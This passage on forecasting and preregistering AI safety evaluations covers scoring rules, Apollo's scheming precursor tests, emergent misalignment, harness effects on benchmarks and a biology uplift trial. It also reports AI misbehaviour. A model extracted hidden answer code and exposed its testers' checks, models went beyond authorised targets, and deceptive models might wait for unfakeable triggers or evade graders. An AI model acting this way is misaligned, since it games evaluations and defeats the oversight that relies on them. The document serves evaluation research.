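The Brier score illustrates how large this distortion might be. Suppose the regulator triples the penalty whenever the model succeeds at a dangerous task, and a developer believes the chance of success is 30 percent. If the developer reports a probability p, its expected penalty is 3 × 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is about 56 percent. The rule is no longer proper, and a developer who understands it will report nearly double its true estimate.

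Chan suggests that the regulator could grade the developer's reasoning as well as its numbers, or look for developers who consistently overestimate across several evaluations. Another option is to leave the scoring rule alone and make the decision more cautious, for example by requiring extra safeguards whenever the forecast chance of dangerous success is above 10 percent. But a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards can forecast 9 percent and accept a slightly worse score. A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who care more about the score than about what others will do with the forecast.

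### Prediction without understanding

Chan was developing an idea that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had discussed about a year earlier in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Hubinger worried about models that try to deceive their testers. Catching such a model requires outwitting a capable opponent, which could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. If behavioural tests became the accepted standard of safety, companies that passed them would have little reason to do more.

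Hubinger proposed that evaluators test the developer's understanding instead. The developer would have to show that it knew what sort of model it had produced and why, with more understanding required for more capable models. He wanted to combine this with behavioural tests, which he thought would remain useful for measuring capability and finding early examples of deceptive models.

Hubinger doubted that asking developers to predict their models' behaviour would measure how well they understand those models. A developer might predict ordinary tests well and still fail to predict the most important case, in which a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. Testers can't stage that case convincingly, because a model could wait for a signal they can't fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody can currently solve. He also pointed out that people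 can predict a model's behaviour without understanding it, for example by studying the web text it learned from or by training a similar model and watching what that one does.

Hubinger's objection is strong against treating good predictions as proof of safety, but weaker against treating bad predictions as a warning. A developer who can't predict how its model will do on a fresh set of ordinary tests is unlikely to know how it will behave in stranger circumstances, and Chan relies mostly on this point. In a follow-up comment, Hubinger suggested a more modest standard, under which companies would have to explain exactly why each past failure occurred. If AI advances slowly, being able to do so every time might be a high enough bar to prevent later disasters. However, that standard would give up prediction altogether, and people are good at explaining things after they have happened.

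### Whether early-warning tests gave a warning

AI companies' safety policies already rely on a kind of forecast. They use precursor evaluations, which test for a simpler ability that a model would probably need before it could do something dangerous. A company that waits for a model to do well on the simpler test before acting is in effect predicting that the model won't have the dangerous ability until then.

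Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, checked whether its own precursor tests had worked. It had built the tests and used them on OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 to measure two abilities that it considered necessary for scheming. The first was a model's ability to reason about itself. In a typical task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles the word, and the model must notice this and edit the filter. The second was the ability to keep track of what somebody else knows. For example, a user asks the model to order supplies for a party that will reveal her baby's sex, and the model has to do so without letting her find out the sex.

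In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. Apollo observes whether a model deceives or undermines its developers or users after discovering that its goal conflicts with what they want. Every test in both sets came in easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research ran the precursor and scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test for each model. It then looked for cut-off scores that would have served as an alarm, ideally ones that supported a claim like "no model averaging 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming." It tried 100 pairs of cut-offs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that the claim was almost trivially true. Precursor scores also explained little of the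 variation in scheming scores.

The easy precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo thinks it designed the hard versions badly. Most depended on a single unexpected insight, such as realising without any hint that something was altering the model's output. Even very capable models often missed the insight and scored zero, so a zero gave no assurance that a model couldn't scheme.

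Apollo had not written down a numerical forecast in May 2024, and it did this analysis after it had both sets of results. This should have made the precursors look more predictive, because Apollo could see which of the scheming tests they predicted best. Apollo notes that someone relying on the precursors to warn of scheming in practice wouldn't have known which part of the later results to look at, and would have done worse.

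Apollo found that scores on the precursors correlated strongly with a general index of model capability, at 0.82, while scores on the scheming tests correlated with it at only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. The precursors may therefore have been measuring mostly overall capability. A company that wants to use a precursor should check that it predicts the dangerous behaviour better than the general index does.

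Apollo describes the work as less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. It also says that its scheming tests mixed capability with propensity, so part of the failure may be due to the target rather than the precursors. It mainly recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

### How past forecasts turned out

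How much readers can learn from a forecast depends on who could see it and when. A registered forecast is placed in a dated public record before the result is known. A recorded forecast is also written down before the result is known but kept private, so readers have to trust the account of the person who wrote it down. A recalled forecast is described from memory afterwards.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an early example of a developer forecasting its own model. Soon after training began, OpenAI forecast how well the finished model would predict text from the company's own code, using a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This forecast was very accurate, and OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the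 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report graphs one group, for which the forecast was close. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI said that it had registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, but the public saw them only alongside the results, so for outsiders they were recorded forecasts. The predictions were about capabilities, not harmful tendencies. They also illustrate Hubinger's point about prediction without understanding, since a curve fitted to smaller models' results can accurately predict a large model's performance without anyone knowing how that model solves a problem.

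Forecasts about how people would work with AI have been much less accurate. Between February and June 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial to measure whether AI tools helped experienced programmers working on open-source software. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Before the assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. It increased the time by 19 percent, which METR (2026) summarises as a 20 percent slowdown. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted had also expected AI to save time.

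METR recorded these forecasts as part of the trial, and they show why recalled forecasts are so unreliable. After finishing their tasks, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. If METR had only interviewed them at the end, they would have sincerely said that the tools had helped about as much as they had expected, and they would have been wrong about both the result and how accurate their forecast had been.

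A forecast can be badly wrong about the average and still contain useful information. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it called the results an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. A blogger, TFD, reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated that AI sped up work by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had said in advance would go substantially faster with AI. The developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. The evidence for this is weak because the analysis was done after the fact and used data that METR considered unreliable.

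Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a result that safety researchers failed to foresee. Owain Evans, who leads the research nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as naming leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. In an interview with Filan (2025), Evans said that his team had surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers before releasing the results, and that "people really did not predict this kind of thing." He later called it a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said that the respondents didn't know about the result.

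The respondents answered without knowing the outcome, and the team collected their answers in time, so the answers count as recorded. But Evans described them from memory in the interviews, without giving the number of respondents or their probabilities, so nobody could calculate a Brier score from those accounts. The people who wrote the questions also knew the outcome, which may have affected how they asked them. I would still be surprised if the finding had been widely expected, since Evans knows of no earlier theoretical argument that predicted it.

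The team found the effect by accident while testing whether models could describe their own flaws. A model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, which made one team member curious. People can forecast only the answers to questions they think to ask, and before this nobody had a reason to ask whether training on insecure code would change a model's answers to unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner.

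Once the team knew what to look for, fixing the questions in advance greatly changed the measured rate of misaligned answers. As Filan and Evans discuss, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a handful of questions the team had picked because they brought out the behaviour, but about 6 percent of the time on a broader set of pre-registered questions. Both figures are accurate, but a forecast of "about 5 percent" would look right or badly wrong depending on which set was used to score it.

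Language models might eventually make such forecasts themselves. In a small exercise in 2026, researchers took four papers on AI alignment, hid everything except each paper's main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together came up with all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of the seven in another. However, the grader, also a language model, counted a proposal as correct if it described the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result. The exercise tested whether models can guess what researchers will try. That ability could help someone drafting a registration think of missing controls. To test whether models can predict findings, researchers would need to ask for probabilities of specific results and use papers published after the models' training data ended, so that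 the models couldn't remember the answers.

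## Resolution criteria: deciding in advance what will count as the result

Nobody can score the forecast "the next model will deceive users less" until its resolution criteria specify more than the prompts, the grader and the threshold.

### Writing the rule clause by clause

The researcher in the chatbot example could make her prediction resolvable by filling in nine clauses.

| Clause | What she might write |
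|---|---|
| Model | The default version of the first model that the company releases to the public as a replacement for the current one |
| Prompts | The 1,000 prompts in the attached file, each in a new conversation with default settings |
| Runs | One answer per prompt from each model |
| Grader | A named and dated version of the grading model, with the attached instructions, marking both sets of answers in mixed order |
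| Threshold | True if the grader marks at least 20 percent fewer of the new model's answers as deceptive |
| Refusals and errors | A refusal counts as not deceptive, but the prediction is void if either model refuses more than 150 prompts. After three technical errors, she drops the prompt for both models |
| Deadline | Testing ends 14 days after release. The prediction lapses if no eligible model appears within a year |
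| Judge | A named colleague at another university, working from the raw answers |
| No access | If the company blocks or restricts her account, she publishes that fact and the prediction is void |

Several of these clauses can reverse the result, even though they look like formalities. Suppose the grader marks 60 of the old model's answers and 46 of the new one's, and the new model refused 100 prompts while the old one refused none. If the researcher counts refusals, the rate falls by 23 percent and the prediction comes true. If she leaves them out, the new model's rate is 46 in 900, or 5.1 percent, against 6 percent for the old model. That is a fall of only 15 percent, so the prediction fails. Either treatment is defensible. A refusal deceives nobody, but if refusals are counted, a model that refused everything would look perfectly honest, so she also needs a limit on refusals.

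More runs make it less likely that the result is due to chance. If the new model's true rate were still 6 percent, it would score 48 or below, and so meet the threshold, about 6 percent of the time. Sampling ten answers per prompt would make this very unlikely, but it wouldn't make the prompts more like those ordinary users write.

The plan should specify a dated version of the grader because companies update models without changing their names. If the researcher graded the old chatbot's answers in spring and the new chatbot's in autumn, the grader might have changed in between, which could affect the difference in scores. Grading both sets together avoids this.

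The access clause matters most when a test depends on a company's cooperation. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A researcher working under such an agreement should register what she will publish if the company objects. She should also keep a public count of void predictions, because if companies mostly refuse the tests they expect to fail, the remaining tests will make their models look safer than they are.

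### What a perfect score can show

No finite test can establish that a model never fails, so "never" is an unworkable criterion even for serious harms. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could plausibly still be.

If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

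Zero failures in 300 runs puts an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate, because a model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass such a test only about 5 percent of the time. A model that fails once in 300 runs would pass more than a third of the time. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would fail in 10,000 of them. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

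The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs are 30 prompts repeated ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, the tester has only 30 observations and the limit is nearly 10 percent. Registrations should therefore give the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs.

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra 0 percent. If the zero came from 100 independent runs, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3 percent; with 1,000 runs, the limit would be 0.3 percent. Either would be a large improvement on Sol, but a company deciding whether to let thousands of copies of a model work unsupervised would want to know which limit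 applied.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR's evaluation of Sol also produced one of the clearest examples of a result that depends on a single scoring clause. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates this from a suite of software tasks. The suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day each, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

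Sol cheated on many of METR's tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to check its work. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

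| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. Two people who had bet against each other on whether Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours could both have claimed to win.

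METR's rule was to count cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. A forecaster who had registered "METR's published time horizon" as the resolution criterion would therefore have needed two more clauses, one naming the scoring rule and one covering the case where METR published a number it did not consider robust.

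The best rule depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. A forecaster interested in misbehaviour would do better to use the cheating rate as the outcome. She would still have to specify the instructions in advance, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

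### Two scores from one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two best scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember.

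ARC Prize's Standard harness lets every model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

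OpenAI had argued for such a change before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but its argument was good, because its own products use those settings. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models under identical conditions, which is also reasonable. Forecasters should specify the Standard harness if they want to compare developers, or the adapter if they worry about what Astra could do in practice.

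Many people accidentally compared scores from two different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

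The criteria should name a page and a time at which the judge will save a copy, because even a company's launch post may change. TNW describes how a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2. A forecast of a rate below 3 percent "according to OpenAI's launch post" would have been right or wrong depending on when the judge checked the post.

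Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize itself predicted that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people to solve a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize reports this openly and adds that its expectation still holds for systems that rely on brute force. But as ARC Prize words it, the prediction doesn't specify a harness, number or date, so a more defensive organisation could have argued that the prediction hadn't failed.

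### The novice biology trial

A study can have a precise primary outcome and still leave people disagreeing about the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. They then worked for eight weeks on tasks with low-risk materials. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

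Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began work. They registered the full statistical plan there after the trial had started, but before the analysts knew who had used AI. In that plan they replaced their original significance test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, because so few people had succeeded. They evidently knew the total number of successes by then, though not how it divided between the groups. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the AI group did slightly worse, so neither test could have shown a significant benefit from AI.

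Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the study, including a warm-up task and an extension task. Using this model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). They labelled this analysis post hoc, so it is exploratory.

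Accounts of the trial soon reported both results. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models gave "no significant uplift" and that one fewer person had succeeded with AI than without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also reported no significant difference, but described a "positive trend" in which the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

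All of these statements are accurate, but it is easy to read too much into each. Readers may take "no significant uplift" to mean "no uplift", but the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a near-doubling of the success rate. The 16 steps are not 16 separate pieces of evidence, because the same people took them in sequence and a group that started well would tend to stay ahead.

A clause stating how much uplift would be worrying could have narrowed this disagreement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for trials of this kind, recommends fixing the smallest effect of safety concern in advance and recruiting enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. It defines uplift as people's performance with AI divided by people's performance without it, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. If the result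 isn't significant, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude effects outside limits chosen beforehand.

The ratio for the biology trial's primary outcome was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If everyone had agreed beforehand that fivefold uplift was the smallest worrying effect, the trial would have been reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but if they had agreed on twofold, it would have been inconclusive.

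The ratio also needs a rule for zeros. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the uplift is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that AI had given people a new capability. But when about 6.6 percent of beginners can succeed unaided, a group of 20 would have no successes about a quarter of the time. One lucky participant in a small trial could then trigger the most serious warning, unless the criteria set a minimum sample size.

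### Precise criteria and the risk people care about

The biology trial also shows why it's hard to choose a good primary outcome. Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks, the outcome closest to the real danger, because someone who fails any one of them can't build a virus. But so few people completed all three that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The single tasks were easier, so chance affected their results less, but they were weaker evidence of danger. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but growing cells is still far from making a weapon.

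The deception test has a similar problem. A fixed set of prompts and a fixed grader make the prediction easy to resolve, but the grader counts only the deception it detects. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, the reason may be that they have learned to evade detection. The new model could therefore meet the 20 percent threshold by deceiving more skilfully.

A looser criterion, such as "a panel of three experts will agree that the new model is more honest", comes closer to what people care about. The panel could examine strange cases and notice deceptions that the grader missed. However, its verdict would depend on its members, and both camps would argue over whom to appoint. The researcher could register both criteria, use the fixed test as the headline result, and say in advance that she will report the prediction as unresolved if the panel disagrees with the test.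 This would leave some predictions unresolved, but readers would trust the resolved ones more.

Researchers can also measure how relevant people think a narrow criterion is. Before the biology results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Because the outcome was precise, the institute could score everyone against the same two observed success rates. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

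The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. In a later survey, they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the trial captures an important dimension of the risk. The increase does suggest that the outcome was relevant, but a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the forecast risk, so the forecasters apparently thought many other factors mattered too. If a survey like this showed that no plausible result would change anyone's estimate, the researcher could choose a different outcome before spending her budget.

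Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more direct check for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Researchers would first show that performance on the stand-in predicts at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This is a modest standard, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. The last step would be to test the stand-in against the dangerous task, which nobody can do ethically.

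### Benchmarks that change before the deadline

A forecast about a published benchmark can become ambiguous if the benchmark changes. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its main index with harder tasks shortly after Astra's release. A forecast of Astra's score on "the Artificial Analysis index" would have had two possible answers unless it named a version.

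The simplest rule is to use the version of the benchmark that was current on the day of registration. But if the organisers later find that some of the answers are wrong, this rule would reward a model for matching the mistakes. Using a corrected version avoids that, but whoever corrects it may already know how the model did, and a threshold chosen for the old questions may be too easy or too hard for the corrected ones. A workable compromise is to accept corrections published before the new model's release, rerun the old model on the corrected questions, and report results on both versions if a correction comes later. If the prediction then holds on one version and fails on the other, it should be void.

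Hong and colleagues set a good precedent for late corrections. After their trial ended, they cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target. They had supplied too little DNA for the old target to be realistic, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favour one group. They disclosed the change in the paper. AI researchers could do the same by asking someone who hasn't seen the models' scores to decide which questions are faulty.

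A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate one model from another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Righetti writes in his post for METR that companies could use scores on these tests to help rule out a danger while models did worse than experts, but not once models did better.

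A saturated benchmark can still settle a forecast that a model will score above 90 percent, but not which of two models is better if both score 99. The deception test could saturate at the low end. If the old model deceived three times in 1,000 answers and the new one twice, a difference of one answer would meet the 20 percent threshold. To prevent this, the researcher can require at least 30 deceptive answers from the old model before the comparison counts, and register a harder set of prompts to use if it gives fewer. She should write both sets at the same time, before the new model's release.

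## The analysis plan: closing off choices in experiments on AI models

The nine clauses in the chatbot example specify how a judge will decide whether one prediction was correct. The researcher also needs an analysis plan that states how she will choose her prompts, how she will turn free text into counts, and which of the many comparisons in her data she will treat as the main one. Experiments on language models need a longer plan than most because almost every step has a setting that someone could change.

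### The choices in a language-model experiment

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in seven groups. The table gives most of them, with an illustration from the deception test for each group.

| Group | Choices | How a choice could change the deception result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Company, version, sampling settings, room to reason, extra training | A model with more room to reason may notice that it never searched |
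| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, system message, number of agents, timing of requests | A model with a working search tool has less occasion to invent a search |
| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, length, added documents, order of instructions | "Check the latest news" invites a false claim more than "What do you know?" |
| Design | Tasks, individual items, answers per prompt | Leaving out programming questions makes the new model look better |
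| Handling of answers | Parsing, refusals, validity rules, retries | Retrying a garbled answer gives the model another chance to be honest |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, exclusions | Counting deceived users instead of deceptive answers changes the rate |
| Reporting | Which models and prompts to mention, whether to disclose pilot runs | A reader never learns about the two models that got worse |

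Sampling settings control how a model picks each word. Temperature is the best known. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at a high one its answers vary more. A system message is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

Parsing, which turns a written answer into data, can introduce mundane errors. Suppose the grader should end each verdict with "deceptive" or "honest" but sometimes writes "not deceptive". A program that searches for "deceptive" would count those answers against the model. If the researcher looks for errors only when the new model scores badly, she will fix the ones that lowered its score and miss the ones that raised it.

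The choices also multiply. Suppose she considers five wordings of her prompts, three temperatures, two retry rules, three treatments of refusals, two graders and two definitions of deception. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 360 versions of the study. She needs only 30 sets of model answers to run them all, because she can vary the treatment of refusals, the grader and the definition after collecting the answers.

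Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually exposed to researchers' choices because they are cheap to repeat and researchers can design them freely. Psychologists also have many choices, but each new version of a study takes participants, money and weeks. Engineers can rerun a standard benchmark cheaply, but its questions and scoring are fixed.

### How often a search finds something false

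If two models deceive equally often, eight independent versions of the deception study have about a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. The chance passes 50 percent with 14 versions. It reaches about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20 versions and 95 percent with 59.

That calculation counts differences in either direction. A researcher looking only for improvements has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a false one on each try under the usual two-sided test, and about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one in 20 independent tries.

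Real tries are correlated because they share answers or questions. If she runs two graders on the same answers and they agree on nearly everything, the second adds little to her chance of a false finding. If her 20 versions consist of five separate sets of answers, each analysed in four nearly identical ways, her chance of at least one false finding is not much above 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Even the separate sets are correlated if they use the same questions, since questions that happen to suit the new model will suit it at every temperature.

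Statisticians can correct for repeated tries. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tries, so each of the 20 versions would need a p-value below 0.25 percent. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent or less no matter how the tries are correlated, although it is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily. But the correction requires an honest count of the tries, and a reader who sees only one version doesn't know how many there were.

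In experiments on language models, results that hold only for one wording may be a bigger problem than results due to chance. A researcher who collects 100,000 answers makes random error tiny, so almost any change of wording will produce a statistically significant difference. Anyone who repeats the same experiment will find that difference again, but it may hold only for that wording. No correction to the p-value can detect this, so she has to try other wordings and report what happened.

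### A simulation with 2,430 versions

Vaccaro measured how much such choices matter by studying anchoring, one of the best-replicated effects in research on human judgement. In a typical anchoring experiment, people who have just seen a high number give higher estimates of a quantity than people who have just seen a low one.

She tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama), with three kinds of system message, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. She calculated an anchoring index for each, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimates move towards it. In people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

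The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. Depending on the settings she picked, a researcher could have reported that language models share the human bias, lack it or have it in reverse. She could also have made the result look robust by finding three models from different families that agreed and leaving out the settings under which they didn't.

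The range probably exaggerates how much a careful researcher could change the result. She would normally average over the five questions, which would leave 486 versions and might narrow the range considerably. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in bias among the nine models. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models are subject to anchoring. Even a much narrower range would still be a problem if it included zero, because the choice of settings would then determine whether the researcher reported an effect.

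### What Vaccaro asks researchers to register

Vaccaro published her proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with a registration template. Researchers who use it record the exact version of each model, the sampling settings, the limits on time and length, and the number of retries. If they can download a model's files, they identify the exact file and say whether it is compressed. They copy their prompts word for word, since even a formatting change can alter a model's answers. If another model will do the grading, they also register its version, its instructions and what they will do when graders disagree.

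They also describe their pilot work, including whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen wordings before registering one. This is a legitimate way to develop a prompt, but if she kept the wording that produced the largest fall in deception, part of that fall was probably luck, and new answers will tend to show a smaller one. Collecting new answers with that wording also won't show whether the fall depends on it. If readers know about the other fourteen wordings, they can at least ask what happened with them.

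A similar rule covers robustness checks. Researchers who plan to test several models name them all in advance and report every result. If each model has an even chance of showing some effect for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, the chance that all three models in a set of three show it is 12.5 percent, but the chance that at least three in a set of six do is about 66 percent. Readers of a paper that reports three successes can't tell which case they are seeing unless the researchers registered the full list.

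Sometimes a researcher can't fix her whole plan at the start because she doesn't yet know how hard her tasks are. For these cases, Vaccaro allows a staged design, in which researchers register what they will do after each possible pilot result. In Vaccaro's example, they add 500 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) if pilot accuracy is below 20 percent, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90 percent. The researcher in the deception test could do the same with her grader. She might register that two people will check 100 of its verdicts, and that if they disagree with more than ten, she will rewrite its instructions only once, so that she can't keep rewriting until she likes the results.

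### PREP-Eval, from the first goal to the final report

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for a whole evaluation project, intended mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established method. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects. They complain that in the system cards published with new models, even the largest developers say little about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out.

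| Phase | What the evaluators do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for, choose measurable objectives, list resources and risks | Goals and criteria for success |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare existing methods, choose or build one, specify the analysis | The design and the reasons for it |
| 3. Project plan | Write a plan and circulate it for comment | A time-stamped registration of everything so far |
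| 4. Data collection | Set up the experiment, run a pilot, then collect and clean the full data | Every change that follows from the pilot |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analyses, check their assumptions | Every change to the analysis, with the reason |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process, decide what to do next | A final report that explains all deviations |

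The evaluators register at the end of phase 3, before they collect any data. They can publish the registration or show it only to a review board or another trusted party, and they can remove sensitive details. Carro and colleagues regard this registration and the final report as the minimum. Teams that want a fuller record can keep the plan in a version-control system, which stores every edit with its date.

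In phase 1, the evaluators state the purpose of the project separately from the technical objective. For example, a company's purpose might be to find out whether a chatbot is fit to advise customers, and its technical objective might be to measure the chatbot's rate of false claims on 1,000 prompts. Recording both lets readers judge how well the measurement serves the purpose.

PREP-Eval places the pilot after registration, whereas Vaccaro mostly expects researchers to pilot first and disclose that they did. Registering first gives a better record, because readers can compare the original plan with the version revised after the pilot. But evaluators who have never tried their prompts will write a worse plan and have more changes to explain. For a new kind of test, a rough pilot before registration and a formal one afterwards would probably work best.

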